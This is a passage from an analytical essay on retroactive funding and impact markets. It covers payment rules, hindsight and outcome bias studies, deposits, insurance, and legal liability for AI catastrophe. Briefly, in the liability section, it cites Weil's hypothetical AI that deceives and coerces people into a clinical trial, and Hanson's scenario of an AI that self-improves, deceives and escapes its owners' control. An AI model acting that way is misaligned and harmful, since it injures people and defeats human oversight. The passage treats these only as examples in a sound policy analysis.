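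The third rule corrects the underpayment by dividing a project's ex ante value by its chance of success. A gamble with an ex ante value of $1 million and a 50% chance of success earns $1 million ÷ 0.5 = $2 million if it succeeds, so its expected reward equals its ex ante value.

| Rule | Payment if the gamble succeeds | Gamble's expected reward | Safe project's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
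| Gate | $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Cap | $1 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Odds-adjusted | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The odds-adjusted rule makes more sense if you imagine 100 such gambles. Fifty succeed and produce $500 million of value, and fifty fail and do $400 million of harm. The net gain is $100 million, which the funder shares among the fifty successes at $2 million each. In general, if a project has a chance *p* of a benefit *G* and otherwise does harm *L*, the payment for a success is

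*G* − *L* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The funder therefore reduces the reward for each success by its share of the harm that similar projects do when they fail. If the result is negative, the funder pays nothing. For a harmless project, *L* is zero, so the payment is *G* and the funder doesn't need to know the odds. When *L* is large, the payment depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can observe.

### What a cap costs harmless long shots

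If a project has only one good outcome and its reward is capped at its ex ante value, its expected reward is that value multiplied by the chance of success. The cap makes little difference to a project that is 90% likely to work, but it rules out most long shots.

Suppose a harmless project costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of producing $10 million in benefits. Its ex ante value is $1 million, twice its cost, so it is worth doing. Under a cap, the funder pays $1 million if the project succeeds, so the investor's expected reward is only $100,000. The original malaria plan costs $1 million and has an ex ante value of $1.25 million, but its expected reward under a cap is only about $310,000.

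A cap on rewards works tolerably well for projects that are likely to succeed, but Drescher thinks impact markets are most useful for young charities without a track record, most of which will fail. Drescher argues that when 80–90% of projects succeed, investors will seldom believe they know enough about a particular project to accept the small rewards on offer.

Drescher doesn't say that the lower value should be the price. One suggestion is that a funder offer $1,000 for progress on a problem, then $10,000, then $100,000, until somebody submits good work. A funder who wanted the long shot above would have to keep raising the reward to at least $5 million, five times the project's value under the norm. At that point the ex ante test determines which projects qualify but not how much they receive, so a dangerous gamble that passes it could also collect a large reward.

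### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

All three rules require someone to estimate, after a success, how likely that success had been. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* warns that hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, will push these estimates up.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, though for most of them this sentence was false. Students who read only the account gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while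 those told that the British had won gave them 57%.

Across all the events, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts people thought mattered. The account's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to students who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had. A reviewer who knows that a project succeeded may likewise give too much weight to the strengths of its original proposal.

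Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 more students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average shift was still 9.2 points. Another group guessed how uninformed students had answered, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points.

Errors of this size would matter to a retroactive funder. Remember the project with a 60% chance of $5 million in benefits and a 40% chance of $10 million in harm. Its ex ante value is −$1 million. If it succeeds and reviewers decide that it had a 70% chance of succeeding, its value appears to have been

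0.7 × $5 million − 0.3 × $10 million = +$0.5 million.

With a gate, the funder would then pay the full $5 million, and an investor who foresaw the mistake would expect $3 million, the same as with no test. With a cap, the funder would pay $500,000 and the investor would expect $300,000. Under the odds-adjusted rule, the investor would expect about $430,000.

The odds-adjusted rule can also go back to favouring the wrong project if the funder overestimates the gamble's chance of success. In the choice between the certain $2 million and the gamble, the true chance is 50%, and an estimate above about 57% reverses the ranking. Under the cap, the ranking stays correct even if the estimate is off by almost 17 points, rather than seven. A funder who distrusts its own estimates may reasonably prefer the cap, even though it disadvantages long shots.

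Fischhoff's results don't apply directly to these cases. Estimates for unlikely outcomes rose more, relative to their original odds, and students who didn't know the result never gave any outcome more than a 44% chance on average. Estimates for the two most likely outcomes in his published results rose by 7 and 10.6 percentage points. We can infer even less from the experiments about projects that nearly always work but occasionally cause a disaster, the kind that matters most in AI safety. Suppose the malaria treatment had a 6% chance of causing cancer, so that its ex ante value was −$1.3 million. If knowing that it worked doubled its apparent odds of success, the risk would appear to be 3% and the value +$1.8 million. The true effect might be smaller, but even a small shift could make the value look positive.

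### How well the experiments have held up

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. They found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's record of replications. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who don't. In a second study, with 608 people, they repeated a related experiment from 1977 and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

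FORRT also lists two failed replications. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly. Together with the successful studies, these results suggest that the bias is real but depends on the material and on how the experimenter asks the question.

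*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) describes a possible way to reduce hindsight bias. The researchers gave 90 people short descriptions of events with two possible outcomes. People who knew the outcome gave it a 59% chance on average, even though they were told to answer as if they didn't know, while people who had not seen it gave it 50%. The researchers then showed the first group the same description without the outcome and asked for another estimate. The average fell to 49%. When participants judged the events again two weeks later, their answers resembled the last ones they had given, whether or not those were biased.

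A funder could easily copy this by having reviewers reread the original proposal, with no mention of the result, and write down a new estimate before they discuss payment. I expect it would help less in practice than in the experiment, because the participants had read about hindsight bias beforehand and may have worked out which answer the researchers wanted. Someone who has watched a famous project succeed for five years also has much more knowledge of the outcome to set aside than someone who read one sentence about a hurricane.

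### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even a funder who knew the exact odds might judge a project by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, called this outcome bias and designed their experiments to separate it from hindsight bias. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct).

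The 20 students in the first experiment gave the doctor an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across seven pairs of cases like this, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller.

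Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision, the difference was still 0.64.

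A funder can avoid some of this bias by putting odds into a formula instead of asking reviewers whether a project was a good idea. This requires odds that someone recorded before the result was known.

### Forecasts from before the project began

People's memories of their forecasts are less reliable than a written record. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked 119 people to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. Fischhoff reports that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

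*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes a similar shift in people's memories of what they had expected, even though the same people rated the outcomes as less foreseeable after learning what happened. A reviewer may therefore misremember the original forecast even while sincerely believing that nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

Drescher suggests preregistration, partly to prevent fraud. It can be as simple as issuing an impact certificate before the project has any effect. Drescher imagines someone who secretly builds many useless machines, waits for a hurricane to change course near one of them, then reveals that machine and asks for a reward for averting the hurricane. The fraud would be much harder if the owner had to register each machine in advance and say what it was for.

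Registration also leaves a record of the failures. Suppose a funder estimates that the successful projects it bought had an average 70% chance of succeeding, but only half of all comparable registered projects succeeded. The funder is probably overestimating the chances of success, and can adjust. This check needs many similar projects, though, and it can't reveal much about disasters that happen once in a hundred attempts.

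A certificate written by the project's founder is hardly an impartial forecast, so the economist Phil Trammell proposed opening a prediction market alongside each preregistered certificate. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. The funder could later use the prices from before the project began to correct for its own hindsight.

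If traders in a prediction market bet on the certificate's final price, they will ignore harm, as investors do. Separate markets on the chance of success and the size of any harm would be more useful, but someone has to judge the outcomes, which is difficult when the harm is hard to trace or takes decades to appear. Traders would also have no financial reason to bet on human extinction, because they couldn't collect if they won.

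Under Trammell's proposal, traders would instead forecast how the funder will eventually judge the project's value under the norm. Traders who expect success to bias the funder will allow for that, so some of that bias could affect prices before the project has started.

Investors might also try to push up the forecast. Under a gate, the project with a 60% chance of $5 million in benefits becomes eligible for payment once its recorded chance of success rises above two-thirds. Eligibility is worth $3 million on average to the certificate's owner, who could lose a lot of money buying contracts at inflated prices and still come out ahead. Other traders would profit by betting against the owner, but only if the market is large enough for them to notice. A funder could get much of the benefit with less risk by paying a few independent reviewers to record their estimates at the start, but it would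 then be doing most of a grant-maker's work.

### Ofer's objections

Ofer pointed out that the ex ante test also lets investors gamble on the funder's later opinion, since they don't know what experts will say about a project's original prospects. If the experts' estimate is far too high, investors may earn a fortune, but if it is far too low, they lose no more than they would if it were zero.

If funders' later estimates of the −$1 million project are equally likely to be $2 million too high or $2 million too low, then half the time a successful project will appear to have been worth +$1 million at the start. Under a cap, the investor's expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 × $1 million = $300,000. If the errors are $10 million either way, the estimate is high enough half the time for the funder to pay the full $5 million, and the expected reward rises to $1.5 million. Investors gain from the uncertainty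 even though the funders' errors average out to zero, and estimates for AI safety projects are among the most uncertain. The problem gets worse when several funders judge the same project and the most optimistic one can buy it.

Drescher agreed that the norm could reduce the risk but never remove it, and hoped to combine it with other safeguards. One is for funders to watch the market and announce early if they dislike a project attracting a lot of money. That should help with funders whose opinions investors already know, but not with funders who arrive later.

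A second objection is that a project can change after it starts. The failing malaria team described earlier began with a harmless plan whose ex ante value was positive, then decided to spend its remaining $100,000 on an untested treatment. Ofer suggested judging a project by its lowest expected value at any point between the start and the end. The untested treatment had an expected value of −$3.5 million when the team decided to use it, so under this rule the certificate would be worthless even if the treatment worked.

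This closes the loophole, but it can underpay honest teams. Suppose the original malaria plan runs into trouble halfway through, its chance of success falls from 25% to 5%, and the team then recovers and succeeds. Its lowest expected value was $250,000, so that is all the funder would pay for $5 million of benefits. Applying the test only when a team makes a major new decision, such as trying a different medicine, would be fairer. But the funder would then have to find out what the team decided and when, and the team would have a reason to describe a new gamble as part of the old plan.

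Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also expect some funders to ignore the rule. A funder might prefer simpler advice, such as to buy whatever impact it likes, and simple advice spreads more easily. Drescher's full definition includes a position on how people with different values should divide the gains from cooperating, so many funders would probably not read all of it.

Drescher's team replied that the norm only spells out something most effective altruists already believe, and shortened it to a requirement that an impact look "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky before the action takes place". This version is much easier to remember, but it covers only which projects qualify, not how much to pay for them. Funders who took "non-risky" literally would reject a good deal of valuable research along with the harmful gambles. If they took it loosely, the bolder of two acceptable projects would still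 earn more.

### How much work the funder still saves

A funder who has to estimate a project's original odds of success still does some of the predicting that retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. Knowing how the project turned out makes those odds harder to estimate.

Drescher illustrates the saving with a funder who supports conferences. Assessing the team behind each proposal takes a day, and only one in five of the conferences the funder picks turns out well, so a grant-maker spends five days on assessments for every success. A retroactive funder who looks only at results can skip all five. A retroactive funder who also reconstructs the original prospects needs to assess only the conferences that succeeded, which takes one day per success and still saves the other four.

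Reconstruction may take longer than an ordinary assessment, because the funder has to find old documents and work out what people knew at the time. If a fraction *q* of projects succeed and reconstruction takes *r* times as long as a normal assessment, the funder keeps a share 1 − *rq* of the saving:

| Projects that succeed | Reconstruction takes as long as an assessment | Reconstruction takes three times as long |
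|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | None: it takes 50% more work than grants |

The funder therefore keeps most of the time savings on long shots. It also still benefits from investors' forecasts when they choose which projects get seed money. For conferences, bed nets and other work that can do little harm, the funder can pay for results without reconstructing the initial odds, since they don't affect the correct payment.

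A funder judging a dangerous project can see that it succeeded, but still has to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. In that respect, it is in much the same position as a grant-maker. One participant in the discussion of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post thought that evaluating every project's original risk centrally would be laborious. The funder's one advantage over a grant-maker is that it can look at how the work went, including any near misses the team is willing to disclose.

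## Making participants pay for harm

Retroactive funders could worry less about a project's original odds if the people who profit from its success also lost money when it did harm. Investors would then have their own reasons to estimate the harm carefully. There are at least five ways to arrange this.

| Method | Who judges the harm | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable deposit | The retroactive funder | When it reviews the project | The investor or team, up to the size of the deposit |
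| Compulsory insurance | A panel of evaluators | After harm appears | The insurer, in return for a premium at the start |
| Recovery of earlier payments | The funder or an arbitrator | After the funder has paid | Whoever received the money |
| Deductions from other rewards | The funders of the other projects | When those rewards fall due | Anyone who has other rewards to lose |
| Legal liability | A court | After victims sue | Whoever the court holds responsible, or their insurer |

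### How large a deposit has to be

In the discussion of *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Harsimony proposed that a project should qualify for retroactive funding only if the people behind it had posted a deposit. The funder would destroy the deposit if it later judged the project net-negative, and return it otherwise. Because the funder couldn't keep the deposit, it wouldn't profit from a harsh verdict, but the deposit wouldn't compensate anyone the project harmed.

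As we saw earlier, the investor in the malaria plan with the cancer risk expects to make $2.75 million. Ignoring interest, a 25% chance of losing the deposit outweighs that only if the deposit is more than $11 million. This assumes that the funder always detects the disaster and traces it to the project. If it does so only one time in ten, the investor has a 2.5% chance of losing the deposit, which then has to exceed $110 million. Even that is too little if the funder mistakes an undetected disaster for a success and pays $5 million for it. The investor then expects to make almost $3.9 million, and the deposit has to exceed $155 million.

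An $11 million deposit also fails to deter some bad projects with a lower risk. Suppose the chance of giving everyone cancer were 5% instead of 25%. After costs, the project's expected value would be −$1.25 million, but an investor with $11 million at stake would still expect to make $3.2 million. If detection is certain and the deposit is $100 million, which matches the full harm, the investor funds the project only if the chance of disaster is below about 3.8%. A donor who cares about everyone affected would have the same limit. If the funder detects only one disaster in ten, the deposit must be $1 billion to match the full harm.

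Harsimony suggested starting with a small deposit and slowly raising it until few enough projects were net-negative. That could work for common harms, because the funder would see them becoming rarer. But if one project in a hundred ends in disaster, the funder could go for years without learning that its deposits were too small. The funder could instead ask riskier projects for larger deposits. Another participant objected that somebody would have to estimate the harm from every project in advance, and that people would pay according to how dangerous their project had looked instead of how much harm it did.

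### What deposits cost good projects

The original malaria plan, which can't hurt anyone, has an expected profit of $250,000. If its investor has to post an $11 million deposit, a 2.3% chance that the funder will wrongly call the project harmful wipes out that profit. With a $100 million deposit, a 0.25% chance does. Few reviewers of AI safety research could promise to be that accurate, given how much Christiano and Habryka disagreed about RLHF.

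Deposits also tie up capital. If the $11 million earns one percentage point a year less than it would elsewhere, the deposit costs $110,000 a year, and the total cost exceeds the expected profit after a little over two years. Many founders could not raise $11 million, however safe their project was.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied a similar rule that lets people take up a risky activity only if they own at least a certain amount. He proved that the best minimum is always lower than the harm the activity could cause. Lowering the minimum slightly below the full harm admits people who still have almost that much to lose, so their bad decisions do little damage. Some of them also have projects well worth doing, which benefit society. This suggests that a deposit equal to the full harm would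 be too strict. However, the result applies only partly to deposits, because people in Shavell's model can lose everything they own, while an investor with a deposit can lose only the deposit and the stake.

Deposits also work only if buyers insist on them. One participant in the discussion expected somebody to open a rival exchange that didn't require deposits and would attract the traders. Another replied that altruistic buyers would avoid it, leaving traders there with nobody to sell to, but conceded that many charities and government funders care less about rare disasters and might use it. For markets whose future buyers are unknown, Harsimony suggested that people could post deposits voluntarily to show confidence in their projects. This might help good projects stand out, but the backers of a dangerous one could decline and would still need only one buyer who didn't mind.

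### Taking back rewards and withholding others

A funder that has already paid for a certificate could demand its money back if harm comes to light. This matters for harms that appear after the sale, but not for the malaria investor, who gets nothing after a disaster anyway. Suppose a project costs $1 million, sells for $5 million because of its visible benefits, and has a 40% chance of doing $20 million of harm that emerges years later. Its expected value is $5 million − $8 million = −$3 million. If the funder always finds the harm and recovers its $5 million, the investor's expected income falls from $5 million to $3 million, which is still three times the cost. At best, recovery makes a harmful project as unprofitable as a failed one, so the funder's original problem remains.

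The contract could require recipients to repay more than they received, but by the time harm appears they may have spent the money or closed the company. If certificates change hands, the person who sold to the funder may have had no part in the work. A funder can avoid having to recover money by holding back part of the payment for some years, but investors will want more money in return for waiting, and it is unclear how well delayed and recoverable bonuses have worked in finance.

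Harsimony also suggested reducing a person's rewards for good projects if they had taken part in a harmful one. Nobody has to lock up money under this rule, because future rewards serve as a deposit. But the rule has no effect on people who have no other rewards coming. Suppose an investor funds only malaria plans with the cancer risk, and the funder deducts all the harm those plans cause. One $100 million disaster cancels the rewards for as many as 20 successes, so an investor with ten or fewer projects collects only if they all succeed.

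| Number of projects | Chance that all succeed | Investor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | $2.75 million |
| 2 | 56% | $3.6 million |
| 5 | 24% | $0.9 million |
| 6 | 18% | −$0.7 million |
| 10 | 6% | −$7.2 million |

The rule deters someone who plans ten of these projects, but an investor who plans one would do better by adding a second. Investors could also put each project in a separate company, so funders would have to know who was behind every certificate. One participant saw this as a reason not to rely on anonymous cryptocurrency accounts, which can't go into debt. If traders used their real names, a certificate from a catastrophe could become a debt, and they could lose more than they had been willing to deposit.

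### Why betting against a certificate does not help

Harsimony raised short selling as another way to drive down the price of a harmful project's certificates. Ofer's earlier example shows why this fails. If the certificates have a 10% chance of selling for $1 million, their correct price is $100,000, however harmful the project is.

A critic who sells short at $100,000 keeps that money nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the critic has to buy the certificates back for $1 million and loses $900,000, so the critic breaks even on average. If critics push the price down to $50,000, they make $50,000 nine times out of ten and lose $950,000 the tenth time, for an average loss of $50,000. They can reduce the project's funding only as long as they are willing to lose money to buyers.

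Short selling does help when critics know something that funders don't. Someone who discovers hidden harm could bet against the certificate, publish the evidence, and profit if it persuades funders not to buy. That would reward people for investigating, which might be valuable in a field with so many hidden harms. Short selling works poorly for information hazards, because publishing the evidence could spread them.

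### Insurance for each project

Another participant in the discussion wanted to require anyone who sells a certificate to buy insurance covering all the harm the project turns out to do. A panel that everyone trusts would assess the damage, and it would be needed only when something had gone wrong. Insurers would do the forecasting for all the other projects.

For the malaria plan with the cancer risk, the fair premium is 0.25 × $100 million = $25 million. The investor's expected profit becomes

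$3.75 million − $1 million − $25 million = −$22.25 million,

which is exactly the project's expected value to everyone after costs. The harmless malaria plan would pay almost nothing. A project with a 1% chance of doing $100 million of harm would pay $1 million, which is much easier to find than a $100 million deposit.

The seller has to buy the policy before the work starts. The participant gives the example of a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. If its founder could wait to buy the policy until the project had succeeded, the insurer would know there was no harm to pay for and would charge almost nothing. But at the start, many founders have not yet thought about selling a certificate.

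Insurers can also disagree about the risk, and the cheapest will get the business. Suppose one insurer thinks the malaria plan has a 1% chance of causing cancer and charges $1 million. The investor then expects to make $1.75 million and goes ahead. This is the same problem as with the most optimistic buyer, except that the optimist is now the insurer. A participant who had first suggested letting the market price the harm later doubted the idea for this reason. Insurers who are badly wrong eventually go bankrupt, but that offers little protection against rare catastrophes, which none of them has experienced. An insurer with $20 million in reserves could also collect premiums on several $100 million risks and hope that none of the harms occurs.

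### People who cannot pay for the harm they cause

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell explained why liability only partly deters people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders them to pay $30,000 or $100,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can't lose more than $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

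In his model, a person puts effort worth *x* into being careful and then has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. Society wants *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* to be as low as possible. A person with assets *y* minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*),

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts. When *y* is smaller than *h*, making the harm ten times larger does not change what the person does.

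Suppose the malaria investor owns $5 million beyond the stake and a court could take all of it. A 25% chance of losing that money costs the investor $1.25 million on average, so the investment is still profitable. Liability would deter the investor only if they had more than $11 million to lose. An investor who holds the certificate through a limited company normally risks only the stake.

Shavell also showed why such people buy too little insurance. If the person with $30,000 takes out $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. This is a reason to make insurance compulsory, but compulsory insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't see what they are doing. An electricity company with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy might cut back on training and inspections without the insurer noticing.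 An insurer could check whether a laboratory had installed the right safety equipment, but would find it harder to check how carefully researchers had thought before publishing.

Shavell considered other remedies, including safety regulation, prison, and extending liability to related parties who have money and can control the people doing the work. Seed investors who help run a project fit that last description quite well. A retroactive funder fits it badly because it learns of many projects only after they have finished, although its promise to pay may be the reason they exist.

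All these remedies fail after human extinction, because no one is left to bring a lawsuit, hear the case or use the money. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments can't pay either. Investors will hardly count a deposit as a cost if they expect to lose it only when everyone dies.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risks while someone is still around to collect the money. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explained that damages could become impossible to collect well short of extinction. He thought the largest insurance policies covered about $10 billion, which is the value of about 1,000 lives at the $10 million each that US regulators use. In the magazine Noema, he pointed out that once a disaster is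 big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to avoid an even bigger one.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual losses. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a clinical trial it is running, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and can sue for their injuries, but the case also reveals that the developer released a system that was willing to do this and could have done much worse. If releasing it created a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy.

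He divides this sum among the victims of the smaller accidents with the formula

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*S* is one victim's punitive damages, and *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*ₐ is its average over all such injuries. If halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. Suppose *N* is $1 billion and a victim lost $2 million out of a total of $20 million. The victim receives $100 million if *E*ₚ is average and $200 million if it is twice the average.

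At $10 million a life, a millionth of the value of eight billion lives is $80 billion, before counting future generations. That is eight times the largest insurance policy Weil thought available, so the damages have the same problem they were meant to solve. They also have to be larger if a small accident doesn't always come before a catastrophe. If a dangerous system has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident first, the awards have to total ten times *N* for the developer to expect to pay *N*. The formula allows for this if *C*ₜ is the loss that a developer should have expected at the start. Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system has done, which would make the awards too small.

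Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster. He would hold owners liable for these even if they had been careful, require them to carry insurance, and set damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

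*H* is the harm to the victims, policymakers choose *M* and *F*, and *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, careless monitoring by the owner and a struggle for control. If *M* is $1 million, *H* is $2 million and *F* is 3, the damages are $3 million when none of the signs contributed, $243 million when four did, and almost $20 billion when all eight did.

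Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that it would not limit them much, because a system can be partly self-improving or somewhat deceptive. He also said that Hanson had no good reason to give all eight signs equal weight. Weil's own formula is tied more directly to the risk, but a jury would struggle to estimate *N*. He suggests that specialists test whether a system could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to cause them. They would have to judge the risk as it stood at release, ignoring the accident. As Fischhoff's students showed, people are bad at ignoring an outcome they know about, and this bias would probably make the developer look more reckless than it was.

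### Objections to punitive damages for near misses

Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the proposal would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted this criticism and said it was why the formula must give so much weight to *E*ₚ. This correction is right in principle, but it relies heavily on *E*ₚ, which nobody has measured.

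Trout also objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional in the United States, that accidents that reveal catastrophic risk may be hard to identify, that courts' estimates would vary wildly, and that companies might find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil thinks awards can vary from case to case as long as they are about right on average. That is true for a large company that expects many lawsuits, but a small research group may face only one.

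Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each large training run. A survey would set the fee by asking experts, including the developers themselves, how likely various disasters were, with payments that reward honest answers. Collecting the fee in advance avoids the problem that nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. But the fee has to follow the actual risk. The US government once charged nuclear operators a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce the fee. Charging too little for government cover can also leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, as in an impact market without penalties. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of this risk in state-backed compensation.

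Weil doubts that anyone can measure a system's risk well enough in advance to set such a fee, and expects the risk to be easier to measure once the system has caused some harm. A retroactive funder must likewise choose between charging for risk at the start, when it is hardest to judge, and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

### What anyone could collect in practice

For AI safety research, the most serious gap may be that victims can't sue over some kinds of harm. Weil gives the example of a leading AI company that publishes details of its model. This helps its rivals catch up, and everyone then moves faster and takes less care. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the company liable for the results. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose safety paper sped up AI would not be liable, and neither would anyone who funded it. If Habryka is right about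 RLHF, it did great harm in this way, and no court would have made anyone pay for it.

Courts are better suited to direct injuries. Victims can potentially sue all the companies that build, adapt and sell a harmful AI system, and Weil says that in most US states they can collect the full damages from any one that the court holds liable. But as of 2024, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American victims generally had to prove negligence. The law also severely limited punitive damages, since courts required malice or recklessness and the Constitution restricted their size relative to the victim's losses. A careful team with a dangerous idea would probably have owed compensation at most. In a talk at Harvard College in February 2026, Weil was still presenting his framework as a proposal, which included insurance requirements that would rise with a model's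 dangerous capabilities.

Insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI. PYMNTS reports in *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that such exclusions were spreading in November through both general liability and professional policies. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, the insurer Berkley has gone further and excluded every claim that involves AI from some policies for company directors, professionals and people who manage money for others. People who run AI laboratories or the funds that support them might rely on these policies.

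The exclusions may lead laboratory directors to take more care because they have more to lose personally without cover, as Shavell's model predicts when insurers can't observe behaviour. But most directors own far less than the harm a serious accident could do, so the victims would go without full compensation.

Even the largest companies can face losses beyond their insurance cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance did not cover all of an earlier $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

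*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions a risk must meet before insurers will cover it. The loss must be accidental, the insurer must be able to assess it, its size must be limited, and the premium must be affordable. A bad reaction in a drug trial meets all of these conditions, but insurers can't assess an information hazard, and the loss from human extinction has no useful upper limit. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues from the history of nuclear power that clear liability and compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to study such risks and demand safer designs. New firms have started to offer AI cover, and Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes four government measures to build up the market. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*,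 proposes requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure themselves against $10–100 billion of damage. Its writer at first thought Hanson's rule would amount to a near-total ban.

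## Refusing to reward dangerous kinds of work

Deposits, insurance and lawsuits work badly for information hazards and for disasters that leave nobody to pay. A funder can instead announce that it will never buy certificates for certain kinds of work, however well it turns out. Enforcing such a rule takes less effort than estimating a project's original odds or collecting damages. Writing a rule that covers the harmful projects but not the best ones is much harder.

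### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Example | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a field | No projects on AI or pandemics | Everything in the field, good or bad | A dangerous drug trial in global health |
| Exclude an activity | No experiments or publicity campaigns | Laboratory accidents, campaigns that backfire | Papers that spread dangerous ideas |
| Review each project | Experts read every certificate before it goes on sale | Harm that the experts foresee | Harm that they miss |
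| Admit only approved people | Founders, investors and funders join by invitation | Gamblers with no interest in doing good, careless funders | Honest mistakes by trusted people |

The broadest exclusion comes from people who build tools for retroactive funding. Hypercerts are digital impact certificates that anyone can issue. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* advises against paying retroactively wherever a significant negative impact is possible, because a private system open to everyone can't penalise people for harm afterwards. It cites Ofer and Cotton-Barratt on this point. It also recommends grants over retroactive funding for work whose value will be no clearer later. Much AI safety research fails both tests. It might speed up AI, and the dispute over RLHF showed that years of hindsight may not settle whether it did.

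The advice is sound but vague. Nearly any research could possibly do significant harm, so a funder has to decide how likely the harm must be before it refuses to pay. Because anyone can issue a hypercert, nobody can stop people from ignoring the advice.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt are most concerned about work on existential risks that people create, such as those from AI and engineered viruses, and about building the effective altruism movement, which includes recruiting new members and donors. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that many projects in these two areas could do a lot of accidental harm.

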